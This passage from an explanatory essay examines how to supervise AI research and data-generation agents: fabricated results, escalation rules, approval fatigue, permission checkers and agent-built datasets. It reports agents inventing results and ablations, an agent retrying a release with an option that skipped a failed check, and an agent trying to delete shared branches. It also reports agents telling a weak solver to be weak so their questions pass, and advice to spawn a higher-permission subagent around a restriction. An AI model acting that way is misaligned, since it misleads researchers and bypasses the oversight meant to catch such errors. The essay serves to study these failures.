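| Papers that don't match their code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
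| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

Judged on the paper alone, Claude Code's work looked about as good as people's. The same reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to 100 papers that ICLR accepted in 2025 and 5.34 to 100 that it rejected. But the small gap between these averages also shows that the reviewer can tell little from a paper, since human reviewers had scored the two groups 6.54 and 5.02.

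Scores fell for all three agents when reviewers could see the files. Access to the files may not explain the whole drop, because the two automatic reviews also used different reviewers and scoring instructions. The comparison by hand is stronger evidence because a number in a paper either matches the results file or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also identified three ways the experiments failed.

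The first was fabrication. Kimi Code invented results or reported comparisons with methods it had never run, while Claude Code occasionally fabricated results when experiments failed. The fabrication label also covers settings in the paper that differ from those in the code, and real references with incorrect details.

Underpowered experiments were too small to support a conclusion, for example because they used only one small dataset or random seed. Codex had the fewest fabrications, but its work often provided little evidence, and it honestly presented that work as a pilot study.

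In the remaining failure, the agent departed from its own plan, for instance by leaving out a planned comparison. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but worked for only 4.1 hours per paper on average, compared with 13.0 for Claude Code. Someone who reads only the paper can't tell that a planned experiment is missing if the paper never mentions it, which is a good reason to save the plan.

The agents' instructions should have prevented much of this. They required every number in the paper to match the results files, prohibited invented results, and told the agent to leave a file explaining why it skipped any step. Codex mostly followed these instructions, but Kimi Code mostly didn't. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference, and running Codex again on more powerful hardware didn't improve its average score.

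Miyai's risk report, from November 2025, describes similar failures in papers written with Claude Sonnet 4. The team generated 18 papers, selected the best three and checked them against the code and results. None of the three cited a paper that didn't exist, but they had other problems:

- They described additional experiments that the agent had never run. These were in the ablations and analysis, where even a careful reader might miss them, while the main results were genuine.
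- One described a step that existed in the code as an option but that the experiment hadn't used.
- They claimed to see patterns in figures that the figures didn't show.
- They cited real papers in places where they weren't relevant.

During development, the team also saw criticism lead to fabrication. When an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score improved. Telling the agent not to invent data wasn't enough. Giving it well-organised summaries of the real results helped more, but some fabrication remained. High review scores didn't guarantee accuracy either. For one topic, the papers that scored 6.25 and 6.50 contained more false numbers and claims than the one the team chose, which scored 6.

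Even a perfect comparison between paper and log would have missed one failure. The task was to tell pictures of familiar kinds of objects from pictures of unfamiliar kinds. The test program processed the pictures in batches that each contained only one of the two types. The agent's code adjusted its scores using statistics from the whole batch, which this grouping had distorted. The score rose, and the log would have recorded the rise accurately, but the improvement wasn't real. Miyai's team says an expert would spot the mistake at once, but an expert who read only the scores would miss it.

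### Who has time to read it

A complete log is a safeguard only if someone reads it. Miyai and colleagues note that making sure an ablation study is real requires going through all the result files. Transcripts are even longer. A 200,000-token transcript is about 150,000 words of English, which takes ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. If twenty subagents each leave one, the researcher has 200 hours of reading. The papers in the study by Zhang and colleagues cost about $9 each to produce, but each took two people to check.

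Having agents do the reading helps only partly. The agents that reviewed those papers had access to the workspace and gave lower scores, but the study concludes that they were still more generous than human reviewers would be. They also counted honesty about negative results as a strength in itself. A model reading a whole transcript loses accuracy in long contexts, just as the agent that produced it does. Splitting the transcript among several readers avoids this, but then if the agent ran the same test on Monday and Thursday and reported only the better result, no single reader sees both runs.

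Arranging the records so that a person has less to read is more practical. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes this for scientific conferences. Researchers would submit their code first, and an AI system controlled by the conference would run the experiments, extract the results and link each claim to its evidence. A reviewer could then go straight from a claim to the relevant run. The AI system could make mistakes, but the researchers wouldn't control which evidence the reviewer sees.

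The researcher with the 1,000-item test could do something similar on a small scale. She can use a program to compare every number in the final report with the results files. She can then read the log entries where the result fell outside the expected range or the agent kept a change, plus a few others at random, along with the parts of the transcript behind them. Suppose five of 100 log entries describe checks that never happened. If she reads ten at random, she has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five, and if she reads 20, a 68% chance. If she finds one, she can't trust the others. She should pick the entries after the work is finished, so the agent can't know which ones she will read.

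Some decisions need to reach her while she can still change them, and a log entry doesn't ensure that. The replacement of the forty disputed items might be one accurate line among hundreds, and she might find it only after the test is public.

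## When the agent should stop and ask a person

To make sure the researcher sees a decision in time, the agent has to escalate it and stop work on that point. Agents also pause or abandon work in several other ways that can look like escalation.

### Escalation and what resembles it

| | What sets it off | Who decides | In the 1,000-item test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The agent reaches a decision it shouldn't make alone | A person, with the evidence and the options | Which of two reference works should settle forty disputed items? |
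| Permission prompt | The harness requires approval for a type of command | A person, about that one command | May the agent run merge_items.py? |
| Scheduled checkpoint | The work reaches a stage that someone chose beforehand | A person, about the work so far | The researcher reviews the first fifty items |
| Deferral | The agent can't resolve something | Nobody, for the time being | The agent moves the forty items to another file |
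| Handover | An agent gets stuck or finishes its part | Another agent | The item writer returns its subject to the orchestrator |

Permission prompts are the easiest check to mistake for escalation because a person approves the action. A researcher who lets the agent run merge_items.py may not know that the script leaves out the forty disputed items. She could answer dozens of these prompts in an afternoon without making a decision about the experiment. A checkpoint shows her more, but only at a point she chose in advance. If she reviews the first fifty items and the sources first disagree at item 51, her review won't reveal the disagreement.

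An agent can sometimes resolve a problem by handing it to another agent instead of a person. In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write programs for a two-armed robot that does jobs such as folding towels and stacking blocks. A researcher agent chooses the technical approach and gives each experiment an objective and stopping criteria. An engineer agent writes the code and tries it on the robot. It stops when it reaches the objective, finds that a hypothesis is wrong, hits a bottleneck that calls for a different technique, or makes no progress after repeated revisions. It then returns the problem with a report containing the outcome, the reason for stopping, what it learned, the trial records and the final code. The researcher agent uses the report to decide whether to refine the approach, change it or move on.

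Passing a problem to another agent is useful when an engineer agent keeps adjusting a faulty object-recognition method and the robot needs a different one. But a person sets the robot's goal, and another agent can't settle what that person wanted. Similarly, if the item writer hands the forty disputed items to the orchestrator and the orchestrator picks a source, it is still guessing which source the person wanted.

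### Five triggers

"Ask if you're unsure" is a weak instruction, because it leaves the agent to notice that it is unsure. The researcher can name the situations instead. Five of them cover most experiments:

- **Exhausted attempts.** The agent has reached an iteration limit without meeting the acceptance rule. For example, it has rewritten the geography items eight times and the checker still rejects half of them.
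- **Conflicting evidence.** Two sources or two measurements disagree, and the project has no rule for choosing between them.
- **An ambiguous instruction.** The possible readings lead to different results, as with "find out whether the chatbot caves in".
- **An irreversible or costly act.** The agent is about to publish the test, delete the human scores or start a trial that would use half of the $500 budget.
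- **A change to the acceptance rule.** The agent can't find enough facts with a current source and wants to relax the date limit.

For the last trigger, the agent should ask a person because relaxing a rule always makes the work appear to go better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's internal incident log. An agent tried to release software, and when a preliminary check failed, it tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another case combined two triggers. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in Git, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

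As with iteration limits, code can detect triggers that are easy to measure, such as the cost of a run, but the agent itself has to detect when an instruction can be read two ways.

When a check detects a problem, the agent also has to pause. The previous section described a paper in which AutoResearchClaw compared eight strategies that all gave the same result. Liu and colleagues report that the system's checker had flagged the identical results during the experiment. Nothing required the system to stop, so it went on to write the paper.

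In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks risky actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If it has no way to ask, it ends the process.

### What a useful request contains

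A message such as "Some sources conflict, how should I proceed?" leaves the researcher to do the investigation. She should be able to decide without opening the transcript:

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which source should settle the 40 items on which the two reference works disagree? |
| Why it matters now | The trial run starts next. A later change would mean repeating these conversations. |
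| Evidence | Both passages for every item are in disputed.csv. In 31 cases one work has a more recent figure. In nine, the works define a term differently. |
| Options | Use the more recent figure, accept either answer, or drop the items |
| Recommendation | Use the more recent figure for the 31 and drop the nine |
| If there is no answer | The 40 items stay out of the test, and work continues on the other 960. The agent writes no replacements. |

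The recommendation saves her time but makes it easier to agree without thinking, which is a good reason to put the evidence before it. The final row keeps the agent from waiting all night or guessing.

The person also has to see the agent's request for input, and could easily miss it in the middle of a long output. *A Scalable Workflow for Herding AI Agents Toward Your Goals*, a practitioner's post about using Claude Code for research and app development, recommends putting these requests in the last paragraphs of the agent's message and in the summary log.

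Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an idea of why Claude Code stops in ordinary use. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 12% were requests for missing passwords or access, and 11% were requests for approval before an action. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions might have been unnecessary if Claude had asked first. (Claude itself sorted the cases into these categories.)

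### When an interruption is worth its cost

Asking takes up a person's time, so it isn't worth doing for every small doubt. A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *I*

where *p* is the chance that the agent is about to make a mistake, *c* is the chance that the person would catch it, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *I* is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong source for the disputed items. If it chooses wrong, the researcher will have to repeat the trial and pay people to rescore conversations, which would cost $2,000. If the agent asked her first, she would catch the mistake 80% of the time. The expected saving from asking is 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80. Answering takes her 20 minutes, which costs $25, so the agent should ask.

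With the other numbers unchanged, asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a mistake is above about 1.6%. It is also worthwhile as long as she would catch at least a quarter of the mistakes. Any computing time wasted while the agent waits should count as part of the interruption.

The weak point is *p*, because the agent usually has to estimate it. If it puts the chance of a mistake at 1% when the true figure is 5%, it calculates that asking would save only $16 and doesn't ask. Over 100 such decisions, asking would have saved $5,500 more than it cost. If the agent instead estimates 5% when the true figure is 0.5%, it spends $25 of her time to save $8.

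Underestimates are especially harmful because they tend to come with errors that the agent can't detect. An agent that learned an outdated count of Saturn's moons will put its chance of error near zero, since nothing in its context window contradicts the count. Under the rule, it then won't ask, even though a person could have helped. The agent can also misjudge *L*. Anthropic lists cases in which an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy and so underestimates the damage it could do.

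There is some evidence that agents have a rough sense of when to ask. In Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. There is also more to ask about in a complex task, so the higher rate doesn't show that Claude can tell its good decisions from its bad ones.

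The researcher can compare the agent's estimates with what happened. If the agent gave a 5% chance of error to 200 earlier decisions and 30 of them turned out wrong, she should use 15% in the rule. For a decision she can't reverse, or a change to the acceptance rule, it is safer to require the agent to ask first, whatever its estimate.

### Approval fatigue

The chance that a person catches a mistake also depends on how often the harness has already interrupted them. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic measured it in a study for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous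 command.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

If the catch rate is 13.6% instead of 80%, the expected saving in the example falls from $80 to about $14, less than the $25 cost of the interruption. At 5% it falls to $5. The comparison is a little unfair, since approving a command takes seconds and the example allows 20 minutes to look at evidence. But it shows a gap in the rule, which treats each interruption separately. If each prompt makes the next one less effective, unnecessary requests also reduce the value of the important ones.

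According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Plans may also deserve rejection more often. Still, a plan is closer to an escalation than a permission prompt is, because it gives the user a real choice to consider.

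The testers had less reason to be careful than people protecting their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product. Willison (2026), a programmer, accepts in his independent commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that auto mode misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's related claim that it blocked every attempt to take control of the agent through planted text.

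Experienced users seem to let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. In the February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This kind of supervision works when the problem is visible, such as a program that keeps crashing, but less well for a wrong answer key, which looks the same as a right one.

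These figures come from before auto mode became the default in August 2026. *Running auto mode in production*, also from Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. With fewer prompts, the user can give more attention to real decisions, as long as the agent still brings them to her.

### Seven levels of supervision

The most direct comparison of when people should step in comes from AutoResearchClaw. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues ran the system on ten machine-learning topics under seven arrangements, from no guidance at all to approval at each of its 23 stages. They scored the papers from 1 to 10 and counted 5 or more as acceptance:

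| Mode | Where guidance came in | Usable papers | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Gate-Only | Choice of literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Pre-Experiment | Choice of literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, paper draft, final quality check | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
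| CoPilot | All six points in the two rows above, plus SmartPause | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 of 10 | 4.86 | 3 of 7 (42.9%) |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 5 of 10 (50%) |

SmartPause automatically pauses for the researcher when its estimate of the system's uncertainty at a stage exceeds a threshold. The threshold changes with her past decisions, so SmartPause pauses more often at stages where she often overrules the system and lets a stage proceed if she nearly always approves it.

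This partly addresses the errors that the system misjudges, because the researcher's corrections count in addition to the system's own estimate. But it depends on her paying attention. If she gets tired and approves everything, SmartPause will treat her approvals as evidence that the system is reliable and ask her less often.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than none and better than approval at every step. They attribute CoPilot's lead to the different effects of early and late guidance. Early guidance makes the experiment feasible. On one topic, it cut a plan from 240 combinations of settings to 60. Late guidance keeps the paper's claims within its evidence but can't supply evidence the experiment never produced. Only six of the ten topics in Post-Experiment led to a usable paper.

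The topic with the eight identical strategies provides an example of useful guidance. In CoPilot mode, the guidance was to check that the strategies gave different results, that the slowest one fitted the time budget, and that the logs supported every claim in the paper. The new experiment found differences between nine procedures, and the paper's score rose from 4 to 8.

The samples are small, though. If CoPilot and Step-by-Step were equally good, a gap in acceptance at least as large as the observed one (seven of eight against five of ten) would appear about 15% of the time. For CoPilot and Full-Auto, the figure is about 4%. So the evidence that well-placed guidance beats no guidance is stronger than the evidence that it beats approval at every step.

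The acceptance rates also leave out failed runs. Across all ten topics, CoPilot produced seven accepted papers and Step-by-Step produced five. If every unusable paper counts as a 1, CoPilot's average falls to 6.0, while Step-by-Step's stays at 5.19. The gap widens to 2.16 points on the topics where both modes produced a paper.

On the topic with the identical strategies, the scores of 4 and 8 came from the system's own final quality check, one of the points where CoPilot received guidance. If the other scores came from the same check, part of the improvement may also reflect guidance on how to pass it.

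The guidance was also scripted, with no people taking part, so fatigue can't explain the difference between CoPilot and Step-by-Step. Every mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have had everything CoPilot received at its six points, plus approvals at the other stages. Liu and colleagues suggest that those approvals added noise, but it isn't obvious why approving a stage should make the resulting paper worse. Luck or SmartPause, which the study didn't test separately, could account for some of the difference. Liu and colleagues also report the number of interventions inconsistently, with 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in the results table, but 19 and 29 in the text.

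Running the agent several times is an alternative to supervising it more closely. The average of 5.62 in the previous section came from the best of three Full-Auto runs on each topic. It is well below CoPilot's 7.27 but above Step-by-Step's 5.19, although choosing papers by their scores inflates it. Each run costs about $3 to $15 in model usage, less than the cost of one 20-minute interruption in the earlier example.

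The most practical result may be that Gate-Only, with three interventions, did about as well as Step-by-Step did with 23. Both produced a usable paper on every topic. Of the 13 runs that failed across the seven modes, 11 stopped when the system tried to draft a paper without usable measurements. The causes included datasets that wouldn't load and missing software. A person could have fixed some of these problems quickly if the system had asked when the experiment failed.

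### Instructions never to stop

Some researchers tell their agents not to stop and ask once the loop has begun. Verdent, a software vendor, quotes the instructions in Karpathy's autoresearch, which include "NEVER STOP". The agent must not ask whether to keep going, because "the human might be asleep". Fortune (2026) reports that the file also contains stopping criteria, but in the passage Verdent quotes, the loop ends only when a person stops it.

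The instruction not to stop and ask keeps the machine from sitting idle. At twelve experiments an hour, an agent that asks a question at midnight and waits until eight in the morning loses 96 experiments. A failed change wastes only five minutes, and the agent can undo it. Even if nine changes in ten fail, the agent has no reason under the decision rule to wake anyone. The instruction suits autoresearch because Karpathy made the important decisions before the loop began.

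Zhao and colleagues also have their agent ask its questions before the work starts. It begins in a consultation mode, in which it discusses the clinical problem, looks at the data and points out requests that won't work. It may not start the project until the clinician sends a specific sentence, word for word. The clinician then approves a specification of the task, the agent carries out its runs unsupervised, and the clinician gets an email at the end.

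One of their projects shows why the early conversation matters. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a model trained to recognise the collapse on X-rays can learn to detect the drain instead. This problem might not show up in the agent's score on the original images, but a clinician would know to ask about it. After the agent took the problem into account, the share of false alarms that came from images with a drain fell from 40% to 19%. Zhao and colleagues would expect 16% if drains made no difference.

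*A Scalable Workflow for Herding AI Agents Toward Your Goals* recommends that the main agent go to the user only with flawless work or a problem it is still stuck on after at least eight attempts. The post calls permission prompts "death" for a system that should run for hours. If a subagent lacks permission for a task, the main agent should first start another subagent with more permissions, then try the task itself, and ask the user only if both fail.

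Eight attempts are reasonable for a bug, because a test can show whether the fix worked. The rule is riskier for the 1,000-item test, because the agent has to decide what counts as flawless. The rule also covers only one of the five triggers. An agent that resolves the forty disputed items on its first attempt isn't stuck, so under this rule it has no reason to mention them. Starting another subagent with more permissions can defeat the purpose of a restriction, and is close to the kind of workaround that auto mode tells Claude to avoid.

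A reader who commented on the post found instead that Claude needed regular input to stay on track. They spent most of the day working out what the specification should be. The practitioner and the commenter may both be right about their own work, since an agent can run for a long time once the specification is settled but can't settle it for someone who is still deciding what they want.

An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. It could send the researcher its request about the forty items at midnight and spend the night on the other 960, which don't depend on her answer. In the morning she would find the question at the top of her messages, with the forty items still out of the test and no replacements written. But if the agent needs to know whether a hedged reply counts as giving way, it should ask before she goes to bed, because the answer affects the scoring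 of every conversation.

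## Having agents create datasets

Once the researcher has decided how to score a hedged reply, the agent can start on the items. It needs a recipe, meaning the prompts, sources and filters that turn raw material into a dataset. It could work in any of these ways:

- Generate items from a fixed prompt. The agent sends a model the same instructions 2,000 times, with a different fact each time, and throws out the bad results.
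- Select existing data. The agent takes questions and answers from published quiz collections and adds objections.
- Revise the recipe along the way. The agent writes fifty items, tries them on a chatbot, reads the conversations and changes its instructions before writing the next fifty.

Self-Instruct, a 2023 method in which a language model writes new tasks from a small set of examples, is a well-known example of the fixed-prompt approach. Later versions start from documents, which reduces invented facts, or have the model reason before it writes. Filtering helps, but it can only remove items, so if the prompt produces 2,000 weak objections, those that remain will still be weak. An agent that reads the conversations can notice that the chatbot never gives in to "I'm fairly sure it's Saturn" and ask for objections that include a plausible reason.

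When the data already exists, the agent contributes by searching for it. The agent decides which collections to open and can look elsewhere if the first batch doesn't help.

### Questions that separate a weak model from a strong one

Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, describe a system from Meta that revises its questions one at a time. In the main experiment it writes questions about computer-science papers, which then serve to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The same small model acts as the "weak solver" while the questions are being written, and a model about 100 times larger, Qwen3.5-397B, acts as the "strong solver". Each paper goes through this loop:

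1. The orchestrator passes the paper to the challenger, a subagent that writes a question, some background, a reference answer and a rubric. The rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer.
2. A quality verifier checks that the background doesn't give away the answer, that the question requires reasoning rather than recall, and that the rubric is usable.
3. The weak solver answers three times, with only the question and the background. A model judge scores each answer against the rubric.
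4. If the weak solver's average is low enough, the strong solver also answers three times.
5. The orchestrator accepts the question or tells the challenger what went wrong. The challenger then writes a new question from a different angle.

The orchestrator accepts a question if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages below 0.5, and the gap between them is at least 20 percentage points. The weak solver's limit ensures that it has something left to learn. The strong solver's minimum is evidence that the question has an answer that a model can work out. The gap only matters in borderline cases, because once the strong solver reaches 0.70, the other two conditions guarantee it. (The orchestrator's published prompt has looser limits, with the weak solver allowed up to 0.65.)

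Meta's *Autodata*, an April 2026 post about an earlier version of the system, follows one paper through six rounds. The first five questions failed. After each failure, the orchestrator gave the challenger the rejected questions and the reasons. On the sixth question, the weak solver scored 48% and the strong solver 93%, so the orchestrator accepted it.

According to Kulikov and colleagues, the first question about a paper is usually a broad one that a small model can answer. Later questions are about details such as a particular step of an algorithm or a numerical claim. Of 880 failed rounds, 80% failed because the question was too easy and 13% because even the strong solver couldn't answer it reliably.

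The clearest benefit is that agents can target the difficulty of questions. When the challenger's model wrote questions from a fixed prompt, the weak solver averaged 0.68 and the strong solver 0.70, so the questions barely distinguished them. On the accepted questions, the averages were 0.46 and 0.77. The acceptance rule guarantees some gap on the questions it accepts, but not that such questions exist or that an agent can find them.

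Each accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average. More than 10,000 papers produced about 2,800 accepted questions, and a final check cut these to about 1,300 by removing questions that referred to the paper, had too little background or came with a malformed rubric. That works out to about 14 rounds per remaining question, not counting the papers that never produced an accepted question. The final check removed more than half of the accepted questions, which also shows that the solvers' scores are a poor measure of whether a question is well made.

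Kulikov and colleagues then trained the small model on these 1,300 questions and, separately, on 1,300 questions from the fixed prompt that had passed the same quality check. They tested both versions on 100 unused questions from each source:

| Qwen3.5-4B | Test from the fixed prompt | Test from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Trained on fixed-prompt questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
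| Trained on the agent's questions | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The agent's questions led to better results on both tests, including the one that resembled the other model's training data.

A single model, Kimi-K2.6, served as orchestrator, challenger and judge, and also scored the answers during training and on both tests. The small model may therefore have learned partly to write answers that Kimi scores highly, which would raise its test scores without making it better at computer science. But both trained versions had this advantage, so it explains their lead over the untrained model better than it explains the difference between them.

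The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of revising the recipe, because the fixed-prompt questions never had to pass the rule about weak and strong solvers. A fairer baseline would be to generate seven questions per paper from the fixed prompt and keep any that passed. If those questions trained the model equally well, the benefit would come from selecting for difficulty, and the agent's learning from its failures would add little.

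### When the questions are too hard

The computer-science rule would have failed on legal questions. Kulikov and colleagues used a fixed prompt to generate questions from court opinions and other legal documents, and the weak solver averaged 0.16 on them while the strong solver averaged 0.72. Most of these questions would have passed the rule, but they were poor training material.

The reason is the training method, GRPO. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. If five answers all score 0, the model learns nothing from the question because none is better than the others, but it can learn from scores such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6.

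For legal questions, a judge therefore decides without fixed thresholds whether the weak solver could learn from each question. It looks at the individual scores as well as the averages, and when it rejects a question, it gives the challenger a specific suggestion. If the weak solver's answers all repeat the same stock legal text, the judge may suggest a question that requires applying a ruling step by step. After an average of five rounds, the weak solver's score had risen to 0.28 while the strong solver's had barely changed, so the gap between them narrowed, whereas in computer science it had widened.

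The legal results are also better evidence, because the test was PRBench-Legal, an existing benchmark, and a second model graded the answers. With GPT-5 as the grader, the small model scored 0.280 before this training, 0.377 after training on fixed-prompt questions and 0.441 after training on the agent's questions. The untrained strong solver scored 0.404. The ranking was the same when Kimi graded.

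The agents' instructions, though, described PRBench and gave both solvers' scores on it. The revisions also cut the average question from 1,569 to 900 characters, closer to PRBench's short questions. Part of the advantage may come from this resemblance to the test.

In a third experiment, on mathematics and physics problems, the gain was much smaller. Accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 50.4% to 51.5% with the agent's problems and to 51.1% with existing ones. On the agent's own validation problems, about 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right had been cut off at the length limit before, so much of the improvement there came from finishing within the limit.

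### Improving the agent's instructions

Kulikov and colleagues also ran an experiment loop on the agent itself. A model looked for patterns in the transcripts of failed attempts, and a coding agent then edited the prompts. The new version was kept only if it produced more passing questions on a separate set of papers. Over 233 iterations, the share of questions that separated the two solvers rose from 62.1% to 79.6%.

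Some of the edits fixed bugs, such as rubric weights written as "+8" when the scoring program expected 8. Others made the agent check whether someone could answer a question without having read the paper, and stop using criteria that deducted points, because these had mostly lowered the strong solver's score.

The reported gain is in the number of passing questions, and a question can pass without being useful. Kulikov and colleagues found that some questions depended too heavily on particular experimental numbers in a paper, a problem that an instruction to make questions specific to the paper could worsen. Some agents also tried to get questions to pass by telling the weak solver to be weak. The team tightened the constraints on the agents, but describes this as only a partial fix and plans to look into stronger safeguards.

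### Choosing existing data for five subjects

The agents in PARETORSI-GYM, which kept notes tagged with evidence, mainly select existing examples from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. They use these examples to improve a small language model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. In each of five rounds, an agent can use up to 40,000 examples or 15 million tokens. It also chooses some training settings and which earlier version of the model to continue from. After each round, it sees the model's scores and wrong answers on five feedback tests, but the final results come from separate tests it never sees.

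Wang and colleagues ran three agents on three base models. They took the round with the best average feedback score from each run and averaged each agent's changes on the hidden tests. The average change was a gain of 2.3 points for Claude Code with Opus 5, a gain of 0.6 for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a loss of 0.3 for CheetahClaw, an open-source harness running a DeepSeek model. The largest gain in any subject was 14.8 points in medicine, but the base model in that run often hadn't ended its answers with the letter of an option, so part of the gain came from learning the answer format.

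An average score can hide large trade-offs between domains. In its first round with the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, Codex chose data that raised the feedback score for code by 10.4 points but cut the score for mathematics by 23.8. The scores for medicine and finance also fell, and the science score stayed the same. Codex saw all five scores and started the next round from the original model, whereas an agent that saw only the code score would have counted the round as a success.

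Claude Code had a similar accident with the same base model, whose mathematics score fell 20.1 points in one round. Wang and colleagues traced this to the length of the solutions. The budget is measured in tokens, so short solutions allow more examples, and Claude Code had selected short ones. But Olmo does better at mathematics when it writes long answers, and the data taught it to write short ones. In the next round, Claude Code chose long solutions and recovered the loss with a seventh as many examples.

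A person might have noticed the short solutions by reading a few rows, but in 49 of the 50 rounds with records, the agent never opened a training example in full. To some extent, the agents' recipes also reflected their own habits more than the needs of the base model. Two runs of the same agent shared about a quarter of their combined list of datasets, compared with 7% for runs of different agents, and using the same base model didn't increase the overlap.

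Wang and colleagues also tried a division of labour in which the agent found the data and a person decided which examples to use. The table averages the hidden test scores over the five subjects:

| Base model | Before training | Best agent | Agent with human selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 26.9 | 32.2 | 39.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.5 | 38.7 | 39.7 |

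Human selection made a large difference only for Ministral, where it raised the mathematics score from 39 to 66, while the best agent had lowered it to 35. With human selection, science scores fell by six points on Qwen and eight on Ministral.

### Automated alignment researchers

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents chose the training method as well as the data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions. They include deception, revealing private information and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. (The 1,000-item test measures a form of sycophancy.)

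Five agents work on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, testing their methods on a small open model. Each agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, then describes a method and its data in a short paper. Other copies of Opus 4.8 check the code against the paper and reject any method that uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes, a separate program scores it, and the agent posts the result for the others.

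An agent can create training data without a stronger model to imitate, as one sycophancy dataset shows. The small model answers a question, and a template adds an objection that begins "Are you sure?" The same model then writes two replies under different instructions, one that keeps the answer and one that gives in. Training makes the reply that keeps the answer more likely than the one that gives in.

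The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to a score of 1.0. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 5% of the other gives √(0.8 × 0.05), or 20%, so an agent can't do well by improving only one.

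Anthropic reports that the best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with sycophancy the lowest. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen.

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it reads. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 12% on one related benchmark and closed only 2% on another.

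The methods were also supposed to preserve the model's other abilities, but the check could only detect large losses. A method usually passed unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The score for following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities, but this check can't establish that.

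### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. They wrote 30 proposals, with up to eight hours for each. For all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human proposal, which the agents overtook after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, compared with $150 an hour for each researcher.

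The agents could learn from their results, while the researchers never saw a score or had a chance to fix a mistake. A small flaw that a second attempt might have corrected could therefore ruin a researcher's idea, and for three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it is inflated by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six researchers, but the first figure comes from winning methods and the second from all the proposals. Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human one.

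Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. They suggest having people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. Agents that started from a human proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

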